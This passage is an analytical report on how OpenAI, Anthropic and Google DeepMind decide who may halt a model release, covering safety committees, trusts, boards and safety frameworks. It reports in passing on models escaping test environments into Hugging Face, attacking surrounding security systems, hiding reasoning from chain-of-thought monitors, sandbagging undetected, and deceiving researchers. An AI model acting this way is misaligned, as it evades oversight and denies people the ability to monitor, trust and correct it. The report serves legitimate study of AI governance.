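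Freedman's point about researchers gives management a reason to slow down that has nothing to do with directors. Management also had a published rule to follow and a recent, embarrassing security failure in mind. It could well have made the same decision without the committee.

On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. It restarted the run on 28 August, saying the new safety and security requirements were by then in place. That may be true, but outsiders cannot tell what changed in those two days or who judged the evidence good enough. A similar decision to restart after a serious failure had gone wrong on 7 July.

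On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and said it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release. It had some good evidence for this. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59%. OpenAI would also restrict the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

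OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. In that day's safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to include anything incriminating there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

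The committee exists to consider difficult trade-offs like this one. Better monitoring was one of OpenAI's main responses to the Hugging Face attack, and its next major model made monitoring less dependable. The directors could reasonably have approved the release, because Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests and the evasion happened mainly when researchers asked for it. They could also reasonably have asked for another month of work. OpenAI did not mention the directors in the overview or in *Path to Astra*.

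Later in September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described this as a delay, but Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had canceled the launch, expected in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Canceling a major product a few weeks before launch is better evidence of restraint than a short delay, whoever made the decision.

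### Who decided what

| Decision | Who made it public | The committee's part, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| Two delays before May 2026 | Kolter, in court | Formally requested them |
| Stricter research controls, July | OpenAI | Received regular briefings |
| Slower work on Astra, August | OpenAI | None mentioned |
| Two-week training pause, August | OpenAI, with Altman and Pachocki commenting | None mentioned |
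| Restart of the large training run, 28 August | OpenAI | None mentioned |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI | None mentioned, though it should have had to approve |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Press reports | Unclear |

Some accounts credit the committee with more than this, but they describe its position and don't identify any model that management wanted to release and the committee stopped. O'Brien described the committee as having the authority to halt any release it finds unsafe. The OpenAI Foundation stated in September that it "provides governance" over safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the business. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that models go to the committee last.

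The committee probably consented to the release of Astra, the Group's most dangerous model to date. If the approval right works as OpenAI promised California and Delaware, the Group could not have released the model without the committee's agreement, or at least without giving it time to object. Paul Christiano, who might have had the most to say about a model that can hide its reasoning, joined the board six days after the release.

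The committee may also have privately pushed for the August slowdown. If it did, OpenAI had good reason to say so, because that would have reassured the attorneys general that the new structure was working. OpenAI's silence is therefore evidence that management took the lead, but only slight evidence, because the committee keeps its proceedings confidential and executives generally prefer to announce costly decisions as their own.

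### The critics' case

Not For Private Gain published its assessment just before Astra's release. It found "some limited evidence", mainly Kolter's testimony, that the nonprofit was trying to oversee the business, but more reasons to doubt that it was doing enough. The coalition thought the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It cited the advice of 27 June, the quick resumption of testing, and an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". It also noted that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors had not been running on the tests involved.

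This part of the case is strong, and OpenAI has conceded much of it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It also pointed out that the models had used security flaws nobody knew about, but this is a better excuse for the first escape than for the second.

The coalition also graded OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of the attack and other incidents. That grade is harder to support, because the rule binds the Group's directors, while staff made the known mistakes in June and July. A bad decision is also weak evidence of a financial motive, since an engineer can wrongly conclude that a test is safe to continue without thinking about revenue. The attack is better evidence that the people with a legal duty to put the mission first weren't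 involved in the decisions that mattered.

Before the release, the coalition had cited a rumor that Astra used a technique that made it more capable but harder to monitor. It argued that, if the rumor was true, accepting this trade-off would be hard to reconcile with the lessons of the attack. OpenAI soon confirmed in its safety overview that monitoring had become harder, but did not attribute this to a particular technique. The coalition also mentioned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026. A watchdog group claimed that the model's release broke California's AI safety law, which OpenAI denied. The committee's role in that release is also unknown.

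A month later, on 3 October, David Robinson announced in an essay for *The Atlantic* that he had resigned from OpenAI and wrote that the company's "culture is broken". He had spent three and a half years there and had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that leading AI laboratories needed the rigor of a nuclear plant.

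Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a product, finding its problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reported that he used the Hugging Face breach as an example. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, which does not really answer his argument about the pace of launches.

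If Robinson is right, the committee's habit of asking for more data before a launch can catch a weak report but doesn't change the schedule that produced it. He saw the launch process more closely than almost anyone else who has spoken publicly, so his view of the pressure deserves weight. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which became public only days before his essay, fits that view less well. One canceled launch doesn't disprove a cultural problem, but it shows that OpenAI can stop one when its own tests go badly enough.

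He was one of several people to leave. Axios listed other recent departures as of mid-August, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, though Bot Mutiny noted that nobody had reported a link with Robinson's resignation. These departures are a practical problem for the committee, which has no known staff of its own. Its directors depend on experienced safety employees to explain test results, and on those employees feeling free to do so.

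### A strong committee, or an undemanding one

Kolter's statement that nobody pushed back could describe either an effective committee or an undemanding one. If management knows that the directors can refuse a model, it will try to bring them only models they are likely to accept and will give way quickly when they object, so an effective committee would rarely face open conflict. But management would be just as agreeable if the committee asked only for things management was going to do anyway, or for delays too short to matter.

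The committee made a formal request roughly once every ten months in the 20 months or so between September 2024, when it became independent, and Kolter's testimony. It is hard to conclude much from that rate, which could be about right if OpenAI's models are usually ready for release when the committee reviews them, or low given how often the company releases models.

The informal delays are more informative. Kolter said the committee had asked for more data many times, which a committee that only approved management's papers would have little reason to do. The requests suggest that at least some members read the material closely and would rather delay a launch than guess. They may also mean that management often sends incomplete files or sends them late. In either case, the committee has had some effect on when models come out.

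Telling the two readings apart would require a request that management had a strong reason to resist, such as a long delay just after a competitor's launch or an expensive safeguard that OpenAI's own staff considered unnecessary. No such case is public. The most expensive safety decisions known, the August pause and the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra, came when management had its own reasons to stop.

The Hugging Face attack is only partial evidence against the idea of a strong committee. It suggests that the directors knew little or nothing about what happened during testing, where a part-time body is weakest. It doesn't show how they behave when the decision about a finished model is theirs.

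The available evidence suggests that the committee reviews releases attentively and that management has so far found its oversight easy to accept. Since October 2025, management has also had a legal reason to cooperate, because ignoring the committee could break promises to two attorneys general. The committee is therefore more likely to win a serious dispute with management than it was in 2024, though no such dispute is publicly known.

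### The annual mission report

OpenAI could publish more in the Group's public reports on its progress towards the mission, which the agreements with the attorneys general require at least once a year. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report is due in late 2026. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September.

The coalition wants the report to disclose when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed a model, and what part it played in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also asks how OpenAI told the committee about the earlier incidents and what the committee did in response. It wants figures for the money, staff and technology the committee receives, so that outsiders can track them from year to year. It also asks whether OpenAI still stands by the promise in its Charter to stop competing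 with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Keeping that promise would require a much bigger halt than any the committee is known to have considered.

OpenAI has fair reasons to withhold some of this. Directors may speak less frankly if they expect their discussions to be published, and details of a security weakness could help an attacker. But disclosing the length of a delay and a one-line reason for it would seldom reveal those discussions or details, especially for models that have been on sale for months. Kolter has already disclosed the number of formal requests in open court.

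The Group writes the report, and the agreements give it a good deal of freedom over the contents. The report must demonstrate progress towards the mission, but the coalition's requests about the committee go beyond that requirement. The company that the committee oversees will therefore decide how much to publish about the oversight. Not For Private Gain expects the Foundation's charitable giving to feature prominently. In March the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is much easier to present as progress than a delayed product release.

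## Anthropic: who can stop a release

Anthropic lets a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors, and relies on those directors to restrain management if necessary, whereas OpenAI gave one committee a specific right over releases. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and one other member of staff still make ordinary release decisions and inform the board and the Trust afterwards.

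Some of the detail became public only when Anthropic prepared to list on Nasdaq, where its shares began trading in November 2026. The prospectus it filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), described its governance structure as "novel".

### A safety committee of two

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. When Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic pointed out that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience is good preparation for judging whether a risky product is ready for the public, but neither he nor Liddell comes from AI research.

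Reuters named the committee's members but did not describe its powers. The board could let the committee make the final decision on every release, but Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does not give it that role. Version 3.4, in force since July, assigns duties to the full board and the Trust but not to any committee. If the committee only advises, its two members need two more votes on a full board of seven to stop a release.

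Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two can act only when both members are present and agree. If the committee does have power over releases, either member could therefore block a release that needed its approval, but halting a release that didn't need approval would take both members.

Daniela Amodei sits on the board's nominating and corporate governance committee. She is Anthropic's president, chairs its board and is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but it exempts "controlled" companies, and Anthropic counts as one because the Trust elects most of its directors. Oddly, the power of the Trust, which is supposed to be independent of management, therefore allows a manager to sit on this committee. The practical harm may be small, since the committee cannot choose the Trust's directors. The board also has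 a lead independent director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

### How Anthropic approves a release

The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make biological weapons or that sabotages its developer's safety work. Its central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model and some that only staff use. It must set out the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

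Staff experts write the report, ask colleagues to look for gaps in it, and usually consult outsiders. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting development or release. They then send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and the Trust.

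| | Ordinary case | When the case for going ahead rests largely on competitors' models |
|---|---|---|
| Staff experts | Write the report | Write the report |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides, with the chief executive | Must approve |
| Chief executive | Decides, with the officer | Must approve |
| Board | Learns of the decision afterwards | Must approve |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Learns of the decision afterwards, but gets regular briefings and can require an outside review | Must approve |

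On paper, the officer has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. The officer's duties include approving development and release decisions, so a release seems to need both the officer's and the CEO's signatures. The policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between them. But the officer is an employee in a company the CEO runs, and nothing in the policy protects the officer's job. An officer who refused to sign would probably need the board's support to keep the job.

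Anthropic may launch several models between one Risk Report and the next. If a new model is significantly more capable than those the company has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy does not require anyone to show this analysis to the board before the launch. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such decisions.

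Anthropic's directors get some information that OpenAI's framework does not guarantee its committee. They automatically receive the internal comments on the report, which should show where Anthropic's staff disagreed with it. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, so management would find it hard to hide a serious omission. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy. The board hears about these complaints every quarter, and promptly if an investigation confirms one that involves a material safety risk. At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

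### When the board and the Trust must agree

Management cannot decide alone to go ahead if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision. Marginal risk is Anthropic's term for the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. In these cases, the board and the Trust must each explicitly approve the Risk Report.

This is a real approval right, and it applies where a check is needed. A company under pressure to keep up with its competitors will be tempted to justify a decision by its marginal risk. It may be right to do so, but someone with less at stake should check. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version by the research organization GovAI, described the rule as applying when a decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. The July text sets a higher bar, requiring marginal risk to play a "major role" in the decision.

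Management will usually judge first whether a decision meets that bar. Suppose a new model gives some help to people trying to make a chemical weapon, and a competitor's model gives about as much. Staff could write that the risk is acceptable because Anthropic's safeguards are good, and mention the competitor in passing, or they could write that the risk is high but the competitor has already created most of it. Only the second version needs approval from the board and the Trust, although the model is the same. The officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy, probably including this one.

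Anthropic has made such drafting harder. The policy commits it to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are as dangerous, and the 200 employees who see the full report could object to a misleading version. It is less clear what happens when Anthropic launches a model between reports, because the approval rule refers to the Risk Report and the policy has no matching rule for the separate analysis of that model.

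### Outside review

On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to require an outside review of a Risk Report, or any section of it, and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and neither they nor their organization may have a financial interest in Anthropic. A firm whose income comes entirely from AI companies should not do the review.

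A review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also qualifies if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate.

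Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then management has already made its decision and may have released the model. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. A reviewer can publish severe criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct, but cannot delay a release. If directors want a release to wait for the review, they have to order the delay themselves.

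### What changed about pausing

Anthropic used to make stronger commitments than it does now. Its October 2024 policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed some flexibility. If the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until it could.

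Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

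The argument is partly reasonable, because a pause by one of several evenly matched companies may achieve little. But it assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than those that continue, and most developers probably believe that about themselves. It also releases Anthropic from its promise when competition is close, which is when management would be least willing to stop voluntarily.

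Anthropic still has two commitments to delay. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end this delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic noted that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. In April 2026 it clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

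In 2025, a director who wanted to stop a release could argue that it would break Anthropic's own policy. Since the revision, the director would usually have to persuade colleagues that the risks outweigh the benefits, while management argues that waiting would let a less careful company take the lead.

### What the Trust can do about a release

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted a trust because the public cannot hold a public benefit corporation's directors to account for how they balance public and shareholder interests. Anthropic therefore created a special class of shares that lets outsiders elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) called this the foundation of the Trust.

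The Trust has five seats, four filled as of late October 2026. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as "providing a check" on how the company develops and deploys AI, and said that the trustees hold no equity in the company.

The Trust has no general right to approve releases under the policy, but it can withhold approval when management relies heavily on marginal risk, and it can require an outside review. Anthropic must brief it regularly on training, test results and safeguards, so the trustees can ask questions well before a model is ready. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them, but the company must also consult the trustees about them.

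The Trust also has a right to advance notice of some actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, reviews the founding charter as it stood in early October and reports that these actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model. The writer assumes the notice is meant to let the Trust intervene through its directors. This right may not cover an ordinary release, because launching a product that runs on Anthropic's own systems differs from handing a model to another party.

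Electing directors is by far the Trust's most important power. It fills four of the board's seven seats through a share called Class T and can generally remove the directors it elects. But its majority has been fragile. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave the Trust's directors four seats, and Jay Kreps, another Trust-elected director, resigned in May. As loops pointed out, the Trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who had followed the issue online, answered "kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elects a majority.

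### The founders' share

Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two of the remaining three directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected the third, Yasmin Razavi. Since the listing, the founders have controlled all three seats through a single share called Class F.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how this share works. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

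Shareholders do not vote on releases, so the founders cannot use this share to launch a model directly. The share lets them keep three directors of their choice and prevents outside investors from replacing those three for being too cautious.

Class F carries no right to profits, but each founder has about 240 million shares of ordinary stock, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. They may well put the mission first, but the trustees, who own no shares, are better placed to judge a release without thinking about its effect on the share price.

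Companies with little or no voting power can also put pressure on Anthropic. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) wrote that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of its stock. Google bought about $10 billion and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more, subject to conditions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Commitments that large give the company a strong reason to keep releasing products, whoever elects its directors. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the governance structure.

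### Overruling the Trust

The founders' 50.1% does not extend to the Trust's four seats. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic could convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent and the support of large majorities in several classes of shares. The writer concluded that any way of dissolving the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Later that month, a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), also described a trust with great influence whose terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

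The prospectus came out four days after that article. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The listing also created Class E shares for employees. These carry no right to profits, and their holders can vote on only a few matters, probably including whether to overrule the Trust.

This makes the employees important. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had no formal say, but they defeated their board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees seem to have a formal say, at least if the founders are on their side. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, and they might refuse to help the founders override trustees who had stopped a dangerous model. But employees tend to trust the leaders they work with every day more than they trust four outsiders, and those who own stock would lose money if the halt were long.

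The founders' advantage ends if enough of them leave. Once their share is gone, Anthropic's board will split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. If the Trust's share passed to someone who did not care about Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

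### A dispute over a release, step by step

Suppose, as in the OpenAI example, that a new model has passed its tests, a competitor has just released a similar one, and the chief executive wants to launch this week. The two members of the safety and risk committee think the tests were too easy and want to delay the release until an outside laboratory has repeated them.

To stop a launch, the directors first have to find out about it in time. If the next Risk Report is not due for two months, Anthropic's policy does not require management to send them anything before the launch. The trustees might hear about the model's tests in one of their regular briefings and alert the directors they elected.

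The directors could then ask whether the launch needs board approval. Management would answer that the model is safe on its own and that the competitor's launch affects only the timing, so the rule on marginal risk does not apply. The directors could most easily stop the launch by persuading the Responsible Scaling Officer to withhold approval. If the officer sides with the chief executive, the policy gives them no other way to stop it.

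Directors can still rely on company law to stop a release. The policy is a set of internal rules that the board approves, and it does not limit the board's authority over management. A majority of the directors could call a meeting, forbid the launch, and dismiss the chief executive if he went ahead anyway. The table assumes that the three directors outside the Trust's control all vote for release.

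| Situation on the board | Votes to stop | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled, and the Trust's four directors agree | 4 | 3 | The release stops |
| All seats filled, but one of the Trust's directors sides with management | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| One of the Trust's seats is vacant, and its other three directors agree | 3 | 3 | The release goes ahead |

With a seat vacant, as in early October, the chief executive wins a tie, because a motion to stop the release needs a majority. The charter that loops examined also gave him the deciding vote when the board is tied, unless he has a conflict of interest. He wouldn't need that vote to defeat this motion, but it could matter a lot if management needed the board's approval for a report based on marginal risk. If the board split three to three, he could use it to approve the report. If the charter adopted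 for the listing kept this rule, he would then need only the Trust's separate approval.

The trustees can change the result by filling the vacant seat or replacing a director who sided with management. They don't need any other shareholder's approval, because nobody else holds Class T shares. But they would have to agree among themselves and find someone willing to join the board during a dispute, which could easily take longer than a week. The Trust would be in a much better position if it kept all four of its seats filled.

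If the Trust's directors stopped the release, the founders could not use the Class F share to remove them. The founders would have to persuade enough employees to join them in overruling the Trust, which would also take time. The directors would therefore probably win the immediate dispute if all four stayed united, but the founders and employees could win a longer one. A halt of a few weeks for better tests might survive, but an indefinite halt to Anthropic's best model would be much more likely to provoke an attempt to overrule the Trust.

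### Independence and expertise

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such decisions is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped select the first trustees, which he thought could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Those first trustees and the people they chose have picked everyone since, which can keep the group loyal to its purpose for a long time but also friendly with the people who set it up.

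An older LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the possibility that the trust agreement would immediately show any reader that the Trust had no real power. It also argued more generally that even a well-meant agreement could leave trustees powerless in practice, because they are supposed to act against people with enormous sums at stake. The Trust has since appointed several directors and gained approval rights under the policy, so it looks less likely that the agreement gives it no real power. The concern about its power in practice is harder to dismiss while employees and founders together can overrule it.

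The complaint about expertise is better founded. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust continues to look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers support him:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a think tank on national security.
- Bernanke is an economist.
- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security.

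The trustees are accomplished, and Stubbs should be able to follow a technical argument about a test, but none of them has spent a career working out how an AI model might deceive its testers, as Paul Christiano has at OpenAI. Neither have the board members Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Outside reviewers can supply some of the missing knowledge, as long as the trustees know enough to realize when to ask.

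Supporters of the structure can reply that a board majority is a stronger safeguard than any committee. It can dismiss the chief executive, cut the budget for a training run or stop staff from using a model internally, all without needing a contract or having to settle what counts as a safety matter. OpenAI's chief executive sits on the board that can replace the safety committee's members, whereas Anthropic's management has no vote on who fills the Trust's four seats. The people who do vote on those seats have no financial stake in the choice.

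That argument is good for a serious confrontation but weaker for an ordinary launch, which will go ahead unless the Trust's directors notice a problem, call a meeting and agree with one another in time. OpenAI's committee has explicit authority to halt a release without first persuading the full board. Any four of Anthropic's directors could give their own committee the same authority at any time. In October the Trust also had a trustee and a director to appoint, and could have used both appointments to bring in people who know how to question a safety test.

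## Google DeepMind: internal councils and Alphabet's board

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. It has no counterpart to OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's Trust. Alphabet's board has authority over its management, but also oversees Google's search, advertising, YouTube and cloud businesses. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and later ended years of negotiations in which the lab had sought greater independence.

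Most safety review therefore happens in internal bodies that management set up. Google has described four of them, and Alphabet's directors sit on one.

### The four bodies

Only Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has a stated power over releases. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the forum reviews each model's launch and "approves model releases". Applications built on the models go through separate reviews.

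That is an approval right, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. But Google's report does not name the forum's members or explain what happens when one of them objects. If they are staff, the forum may be strict with a product team, but Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, could presumably overrule it, which is the usual weakness of an internal council.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, April 2025) describes two older advisory councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published statement of how it means to develop AI. Its co-chairs at the time were Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility. Ibrahim's seniority can help the council get a team's attention, which matters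 because its power is mostly persuasion, but she belongs to the management it might need to oppose. Management also controls the AI Principles, which Google revised in 2025.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The council analyses the risks of such systems, recommends safety measures, and works with the Responsibility and Safety Council on reviews. Legg is well qualified to lead it, but its recommendations are not binding.

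The AGI Futures Council is unusual among these councils because it brings together members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. It gives both groups "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its subjects include technical safety and security, spreading the benefits of AI, ambitious scientific projects and international standards. None of these concerns whether to release a particular model.

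| Body | Known members | Power over a release | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Approves or refuses | Google's executives, presumably |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs in 2025: Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Advises | Whoever receives the advice |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg leads it | Advises | Whoever receives the advice |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Advises, on long-term questions | The board and management |

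Google's descriptions leave out who appoints the members and for how long. Presumably management chooses its own people, as it does at OpenAI, and the board has some say over which directors join the AGI Futures Council.

### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the most dangerous capabilities. The current version is 3.1, dated 17 April, which was still the newest in late September according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

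The framework has two sets of thresholds. A model at a Critical Capability Level could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping people with modest resources carry out a biological attack. Tracked Capability Levels, new in this version, are lower and cover significant but not severe harm. Google also sets alert thresholds just below the critical levels to flag when a model may reach a critical level before its next assessment.

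Google tests each new frontier model before its first release outside the company. If the model has reached a threshold, staff develop safeguards, try to break them and write an assessment of the remaining risk. At a critical level, they also need a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. Google may then release the model "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

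This is a fairly strict approval requirement, since Google must hold the model until somebody agrees. But Google doesn't identify the "appropriate governance function". It could be the Launch Review forum, one of the councils, a single executive, or a different body for each kind of risk. The framework's section on governance is three sentences long and refers to responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and procedures for escalating a decision. It does not mention Alphabet's board.

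| Situation | What the framework requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below every threshold | Google treats the risk as acceptable | No separate decision |
| It has reached a threshold for misuse, and Google wants to release it | An assessment of the remaining risk, with a safety case at a critical level | "The appropriate governance function" |
| It has reached a threshold for misuse, but only staff will use it | Adequate security for the model's weights, but no review of other safeguards | Not specified |
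| It has reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment | The same assessment, for releases and for high-risk internal use | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Google wants to give it to a few trusted testers | Google may skip the capability assessment if the risk is acceptable | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Google wants to change the framework | A review at least once a year | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

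Google's rule for models below the thresholds is weaker than OpenAI's. Google deems these models acceptable for release because they "should not" have the capabilities that would contribute much to serious harm, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can refuse a model that has passed every test. A reviewer at Google who suspected the tests had missed something could still object under the AI Principles or in the launch review, but could not cite the framework in support.

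Google's staff may also consider competitors' models when judging how much danger a new model adds. If a new Gemini model would help attackers break into hospital networks, but a rival already sells one that is as capable and less well protected, they may conclude that Google's adds little danger. Anthropic's board and Trust must approve a decision that rests largely on such an argument, whereas at Google the same unnamed function decides. Google may also accept weaker security than it recommends if the protection matches what other developers give similar models.

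The rules on internal use are better than they first appear. One of the new tracked levels, for stealth and situational awareness, applies when Google cannot rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control. Google must then periodically assess the danger, including from high-risk use by its own staff. But "further development" needs no such review of safeguards. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and it isn't obvious whether Google would class a test like that as internal use or development.

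A GovAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, liked the new thresholds and tighter security but found the governance section thin because it does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The researcher also noticed that the text now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". This may be a stylistic change, but it could mean that the function that accepts the risk is now outside Google DeepMind.

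Google could publish the rank of the person who makes the final decision, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Its internal procedures may be more detailed than its public ones, and it may reorganize so often that it would have to keep correcting a published list of committees, but neither would stop it from disclosing that rank.

### Alphabet's directors and founders

The AGI Futures Council is the clearest link between Alphabet's board and AI risk. It probably does some good, because directors who discuss safety with senior managers hear about plans early and can ask awkward questions informally. But some of its members are not directors, so it is not a board committee and its recommendations are not binding, even when every director on it agrees.

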